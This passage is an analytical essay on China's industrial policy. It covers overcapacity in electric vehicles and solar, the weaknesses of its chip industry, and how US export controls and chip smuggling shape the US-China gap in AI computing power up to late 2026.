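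Suppose that buyers want a million cars a year and ten cities each support a carmaker that can build 200,000. Together the carmakers can build two million, so on average they use only half their capacity. They have already paid for their buildings and machines, so selling another car at a low price is better than not selling it, as long as the price covers parts and labour. One carmaker cuts its prices and the others follow, until few of them cover their full costs. The weakest would normally close, but their cities may keep them going with grants or loans.

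Solar companies are in an especially bad position because their panels are so similar that they compete mostly on price. Wang and Kroeber call China's control of the solar supply chain a triumph for the state, but say it leaves the companies with "minuscule profits". They say makers of electric cars and smartphones have much the same problem.

The effects show up in national figures. Boullenois and colleagues report that China's producer price index fell every month from September 2022 to February 2026, and that industrial profit margins are at their lowest in at least a decade. Wang and Kroeber themselves point out that companies with thin margins have less to spend on research. Boullenois and colleagues found signs of this in biotech, software, specialty chemicals and computer hardware. But their figures on research spending stop at 2024 and leave out carmakers and solar companies, where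 price competition has been fierce. It is plausible that price wars weaken research, but there is less evidence for that than for falling prices and profits.

Wang and Kroeber think the market is already correcting itself. The number of Chinese electric-vehicle makers has fallen from 57 to 49 since 2022, while the share with monthly sales of 10,000 cars or more has risen from under a quarter to a third. But most of the consolidation is still to come if AlixPartners, a consultancy cited by the Commission, is right that only 15 Chinese electric-vehicle brands will remain by 2030. The Commission reports that more than 100 brands were on sale in 2024, which exceeds the number of makers partly because one company can own several brands.

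Local rivalry also helped produce the winners. ChinaTalk's *The Rise of China's Electric Vehicle Industry* (2026), a discussion with Fengming Lu of the Australian National University, credits the industry's growth to entrepreneurs and local officials more than to central planning. They worked around Beijing's regulations and the big state-owned companies, and raised private and foreign capital. The Commission adds that competition forced the surviving firms to become efficient, which is why companies like BYD do so well abroad. Some of the duplication was therefore a costly way to find out which carmakers were good. This is probably the best argument for tolerating the waste, though Wang and Kroeber don't make it.

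### Can China afford the waste?

Wang and Kroeber call the waste "a side-effect of achieving leadership in the industries of the future". They write that Beijing has begun to withdraw excessive subsidies, and they expect smaller, less efficient companies to leave the market.

They are partly right about the subsidies. In its 2025 budget report, the central government proposed a list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. New rules that December aimed to reduce duplicate guidance funds. The number of new funds had already fallen by 32 per cent in 2024, and the capital pledged to them by 37 per cent, according to the Lowy Institute. Average grants to listed companies also fell that year, for the first time since at least 2016. Beijing is worried about waste, but it is also short of money. Boullenois and colleagues put government revenue at only 15.4 per cent of GDP in 2025, less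 than half the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

But Beijing has been reluctant to let weak companies fail. Boullenois and colleagues find that it is still supporting industries with overcapacity and pushing them to upgrade, rather than closing plants. They estimate that trade-in payments and tax exemptions for car buyers reached a record 342 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in 2025. Such subsidies mostly persuade people to buy sooner, so sales are likely to weaken later. Rhodium finds that support is spreading to more industries, including struggling ones. This makes the orderly consolidation that Wang and Kroeber expect less likely.

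Chinese residents bear part of the cost. The Commission found that local governments short of money had mostly cut spending in areas such as community services and domestic security, and had so far kept funding high-tech companies. Wang and Kroeber admit that low profits also make companies cautious about hiring and raising wages. They judge the waste tolerable by Beijing's priorities, though workers whose pay has stopped rising may well disagree.

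Wang and Kroeber's judgement that the progress is worth the waste looks sound for now, given Beijing's priorities. China's trade in the plan's sectors went from a deficit of $128 billion in 2015 to a surplus of $179 billion in 2025. Boullenois and colleagues, who are much more critical of the system, still think Beijing can fund industry far more generously than most countries for at least the next five years. After that, much depends on research spending. If low profits keep companies from investing in new technology, the waste will begin to undermine the progress.

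## Semiconductors and artificial intelligence

In his 2025 letter, Wang views Chinese industry favourably, except in semiconductors and aviation. The weakness in chips also affects artificial intelligence, because companies need many advanced chips to train and run their models.

### Why chips are harder than batteries

In Noahpinion's *Dan Wang, China specialist* (2023), an interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, Wang said that Chinese firms do well where the science is mature and the difficulty lies in manufacturing. Scientists understand solar cells and batteries fairly well, but assembling a battery takes about ten steps, from filling the cell to sealing it, and each step has to lead perfectly into the next. Chinese firms learned to do this in the electronics industry.

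China struggles with products that combine several sciences. Chips draw on electrical engineering, chemistry and computer science, and aircraft on aerodynamics, materials science and mechanical engineering. Wang thought Chinese science was improving but still fairly weak, and saw the country's failure to produce mRNA vaccines as another sign of that weakness.

The distinction describes chips and aircraft well, but it doesn't reliably predict which industries China will master. Petrol engines are an old technology, yet Chinese carmakers could not beat Toyota or Volkswagen at making them. When Smith asked whether the distinction explained this, Wang answered "a bit of everything" and mostly gave other reasons why China had done better with electric cars, such as its existing battery industry. The distinction also implies that Chinese firms should do badly at AI, because the science is new.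 In 2023 Wang was puzzled that so many Chinese researchers and patents had produced no popular chatbots or image generators, but Chinese AI companies have since done much better than the distinction would suggest.

Chinese chipmakers also depend on foreign tools. In his interview with The Wire China, Wang said that Chinese companies had worked out the basics of most parts of the industry but led in none. They were fairly good at designing chips but found manufacturing harder, because it takes billions of dollars of equipment and extensive process knowledge. They were weakest in chipmaking machines, which come mostly from the United States, with some from Japan and Europe, and in design software, which is almost entirely American. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, identified the same two weaknesses.

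Wang still expected China to catch up eventually, partly because the leading companies were slowing down. Each new generation of chips costs more to develop, and if they stop advancing, their followers will have time to reach them. He also pointed out that many new uses for chips, such as traffic lights, don't need advanced ones. And Chinese chipmakers had far better customers than before. Twenty years earlier, most electronics companies in China were Taiwanese computer makers that saw no reason to buy inferior Chinese chips. By 2020, Wang wrote in his article for the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine, Chinese chipmakers could sell to large Chinese phone brands and to DJI, which had 70 per cent of the world market for consumer drones.

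His estimates of the gap did not shrink at first. Early in 2021 he put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, about five years behind the Taiwanese market leader TSMC, an estimate he called generous. In 2023 he told Smith that China was "at best 10 years behind" in making the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing in phones and servers. These were rough remarks in interviews, so the difference may not mean that China had fallen further behind, but they don't indicate that it was catching up in the first years of American sanctions.

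### What the state got for its money

In *China's Sputnik Moment* (2021), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Wang wrote that China's chip policy had "failed", with a few modest successes and many floundering companies. An advisory document he cites sets a remarkably exact goal for 2030, between 49.10 and 75.13 per cent of the domestic market, and expects China to master extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, by 2025. That deadline was far too ambitious, since Wang thought in 2023 that China was still more than ten years behind in lithography equipment.

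In their 2025 essay, Wang and Kroeber put direct state support for the semiconductor industry at more than $100 billion since 2014. They write that some of the projects were outright frauds, and that business people and officials stole from legitimate ones. Since 2022, China has jailed more than a dozen senior figures in the industry for corruption, including the chief of the Big Fund and the head of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-owned group that had tried to buy the American memory-chip maker Micron in 2015. Beijing also fired two ministers of industry and information technology for graft. Their ministry ran Made in China 2025 day to day.

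The corruption therefore reached the people who decided where the money went. Wang and Kroeber don't estimate how much was lost, so it is hard to know how far theft held the industry back. China also wasted a lot of money on electric cars and still came to lead the world in them. The technical difficulty of chips and the lack of foreign tools probably explain the slow progress better than corruption does.

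### How sanctions changed companies' incentives

Wang's main argument about chips is that American export controls achieved what Chinese planning had not. He made it in a Bloomberg column of 18 December 2020, "New U.S. Restrictions Will Help Make China Great Again". The column appears in the notes to *Assessing Chinese Industrial Policy and the Impact of U.S. Export Controls* (2021), a podcast with Wang from the think tank ITIF. His 2020 letter and the *Foreign Affairs* essay explain his reasoning more fully.

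Before the sanctions, Chinese officials wanted companies to buy domestic parts, but the best private companies avoided doing so. They had to compete with foreign firms, so they bought the best components available, which were mostly American. Huawei designed its own phone processors but otherwise used about as much American hardware as Apple put in the iPhone. Wang thought Huawei would never have grown so large if it had done what the state wanted.

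Washington then made American suppliers unreliable. In 2018 it cut off the telecoms company ZTE, whose operations collapsed. It put Huawei on an export blacklist in May 2019, and in August 2020 it began requiring even foreign companies to get licences to sell products based on American technology to Huawei. SMIC and DJI were on the blacklist by the end of that year. Other Chinese companies could see that they might be next. One told Wang that American political decisions had become as unpredictable as major earthquakes. He also cites a report in the *Economist* that even poultry farmers were wondering whether they could keep importing chicks.

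Huawei now needed local suppliers and had the money to help them. Wang compared the company with NASA in the 1960s, which bought early integrated circuits for their performance and would pay almost any price. Small Chinese companies that once had no chance of selling to Huawei received orders, cash and technical advice. They could improve by working for a demanding customer, which is how Wang thinks companies gain process knowledge.

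By this point private companies wanted a supply of parts that Washington could not cut off, as the state always had. They had also lost their best excuse for refusing to buy Chinese parts. Wang told The Wire China that the next big government plan mattered less than what private firms were doing, and that Made in China 2025 had become "much less relevant". He thought the United States should keep screening Chinese investments and prosecuting trade secret theft, but roll back its most punitive restrictions.

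Others disagreed about how much the sanctions mattered. According to The China Project's *U.S. blacklists China's top chipmaker and world's biggest consumer drone company*, the China-watcher Bill Bishop called the December 2020 measures "far more symbolic than substantive". Fuller, whose view was closer to Wang's, expected wider sanctions to make more companies, including foreign ones, willing to cooperate with Beijing.

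Wang is convincing about the change in incentives, but he probably overstated how much the plan needed it. He wrote in 2021 that without the harsher sanctions, Made in China 2025 would have gone "the usual way", with inefficient state-owned companies and ministries in charge. Yet the plan's best result came in electric vehicles, and none of the sanctioned companies he named was making cars at the time. Sanctions may have been necessary to create customers for Chinese chips, because good foreign ones were easy to buy, but they weren't necessary in every industry.

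### Huawei and SMIC under sanctions

In 2021 Wang reported that Huawei's phone sales were collapsing and that the company had turned to car parts and technology for fish farms. He told The Wire China that a Huawei without phones and 5G base stations would not be "the Huawei we used to know". In 2025 he and Kroeber wrote that it was recognisably the same company, and also one of China's leading chip innovators, after spending billions to replace American chips. Its 2024 revenue was back to its 2019 level.

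SMIC has doubled its revenue since the United States sanctioned it in 2020. It has also learned to make seven-nanometre chips, which few people expected under the sanctions. A smaller number of nanometres means a more advanced generation of chips.

This evidence shows that the controls didn't destroy either company, but it doesn't show that they made China's chip industry stronger than it would have been without them. Huawei needed five years to get back to where it started. SMIC's revenue could have risen because Chinese customers had fewer foreign chips to choose from, and Wang and Kroeber admit that it remains far less profitable than TSMC. The most advanced chips were at five nanometres when Wang spoke to The Wire China in early 2021, so SMIC's breakthrough took it to a generation that the leaders had already passed. The evidence also covers only companies that survived. Wang himself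 wrote that Fujian Jinhua, once China's leading memory-chip maker, failed after Washington cut it off.

Wang thought it likely that after ten years China would have advanced further with Washington's controls than without them, a more careful forecast than the title of his Bloomberg column. Even when that period ends in 2031, nobody will be able to observe how far China would have advanced without the controls.

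### The case that the controls work

Some defenders of the controls would say Wang is measuring the wrong thing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are aimed mainly at AI, which needs enormous computing power, and only secondarily at chips. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 specialised processors, and some experts expect the figure to reach millions by 2030. On this view, the controls succeed if Chinese AI companies have much less computing power than American ones, however well SMIC is doing.

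By that measure China is far behind. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Rhodium estimates how the American lead would change under two policies. In one, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the big US cloud providers. In the other, Washington blocks chip smuggling, restricts renting and withdraws Nvidia's licences to sell its H200 chip to China. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how many AI chips China can make itself.

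| US policy | American lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese chip production, strict enforcement leaves China with less computing power relative to the United States. But Wang argues that strict controls also encourage Chinese chipmakers to produce more. If he is right, the realistic choice is between deals with slow growth and strict enforcement with fast growth, and in both cases the United States has five times as much computing power as China in 2030. Strict enforcement would give the United States a larger lead for a few years, but China would end up much less dependent on American chips. If Wang is wrong and Chinese factories can't expand without foreign tools, strict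 enforcement leads to a 17-fold gap.

Loose enforcement also complicates the evidence so far. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They cite trade figures in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where they went first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Some of these are ordinary, unrestricted servers, but Nanos and colleagues think the high average prices show that many contain AI chips.

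Wang and Kroeber wrote that the restrictions "did little to prevent the rise of DeepSeek", the Chinese company whose reasoning model impressed Silicon Valley in 2025. This is a fair criticism of the controls as Washington enforced them, but it is much weaker evidence of what controls without large gaps would do.

The smuggling also fits poorly with Wang's account of incentives. Chinese AI companies had good reason to fear losing their American supplies, yet many still went to great trouble to get Nvidia chips instead of switching to Chinese ones. Rhodium describes Beijing as trying to give up American chips to become self-reliant, so the state still seems keener on self-reliance than the companies are. Their interests match only when companies really cannot get the foreign product.

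### Power and talent against scarce chips

Wang was slow to take Chinese AI seriously. In his 2019 letter, he conceded that Chinese firms might lead in AI but called it "mostly a vague product". In his 2025 letter, he thought China was behind the United States "but not by years", and he listed several advantages that might help it make up for having fewer chips.

One is electricity. American generating capacity has barely grown since 2000, while China's rose from a third of the American level in 2000 to more than two and a half times that level by 2024. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a cluster of AI chips that have less memory and slower access to it than Nvidia's. A contributor to *Is China About to Produce the Next 'Sputnik Moment'?*, a 2025 ChinaFile discussion that Jeremy Goldkorn introduced, wrote that the cluster matches or beats Nvidia's best product by using more energy, which matters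 less in a country with plenty of power.

Electricity can make up for inefficient chips, but China still has to make or buy enough of them. *Chips*, research from Wang's former employer Gavekal, says that the Chinese AI industry already struggles to get enough advanced chips. Wang seems to accept this, since he writes that China might do better "when compute is no longer the main bottleneck". Until then, China can't take full advantage of its cheap power.

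Talent is another partial offset. A large share of the world's AI researchers, including many at American labs, have degrees from Chinese universities. Wang acknowledges that many prefer to stay in the United States, where they may earn ten times as much, have more computing power and work with the best people. But he thinks some will go home because of American immigration policy, the expectation of a safer or more enjoyable life in Shanghai, or a wish to be near their families. He gives no figures for how many have returned, so this is more a risk for the United States than a current strength for China.

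Wang also expects China to be good at applying AI. Chinese companies have been more interested in building it into robots and production lines than in creating superintelligence, and the party is used to organising society-wide efforts. He therefore dislikes talk of an AI race with a finish line, and prefers to ask which country will make better use of the technology over many years.

His view of the export controls depends on this long horizon. He concedes that they make sense to people who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive and permanent advantage. If that happens within a few years, Chinese substitutes for American chips will arrive too late to matter. Wang doubts that the first country would gain such an advantage, because Chinese labs are close enough to follow soon after, as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic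 bomb. Rhodium describes the same disagreement among Americans in late 2026 over AI that builds its own successors. Rhodium thinks full automation of this kind is not yet possible but may be near. If it makes a small lead grow rapidly, being a few months behind could matter much more than Wang assumes.

### The six-month gap in late 2026

In August 2025 Wang and Kroeber wrote, based on technical benchmarks, that Chinese language models were "at most, six months behind American leaders" and that the gap was steadily shrinking. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post of 29 November, writes that the American lead grew from between three and six months to nine. This is one commentator's rough estimate, but it suggests that the gap stopped shrinking. Such comparisons also leave out any stronger models that American labs have not released. Wang's later, looser phrase, "not by years", has held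 up better than the six-month claim.

Parekh credits the Chinese labs' earlier progress to three things from the United States: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the answers of American models, which Chinese labs used to train their own. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against all three. A Commerce Department rule of 19 November closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power overseas. According to Rhodium, the rule also added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips were likely to reach China, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

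Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But the rule has gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear. If Chinese labs lose overseas computing power and have to release models less often, they could fall further behind American labs between releases, even if each new model is no further behind at launch than before. Suppose a Chinese lab's new model is six months behind the best American one when it comes out. If the lab releases its next model six months later, it is never more than about a year behind, but if it has to wait a year, it can fall 18 months behind.

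The November rule is a harder test of Wang's theory than the sanctions on Huawei were, because Chinese AI companies had until then found ways to keep using Nvidia chips. Lawfare has published an argument similar to Wang's, that tighter controls make Chinese AI firms more dependent on the state's resources and so more willing to follow its priorities. Parekh cites a *New York Times* report that Huawei is now central to China's AI effort. With Nvidia chips harder to get, Huawei should have plenty of customers, and will be limited by how many good chips it can supply.
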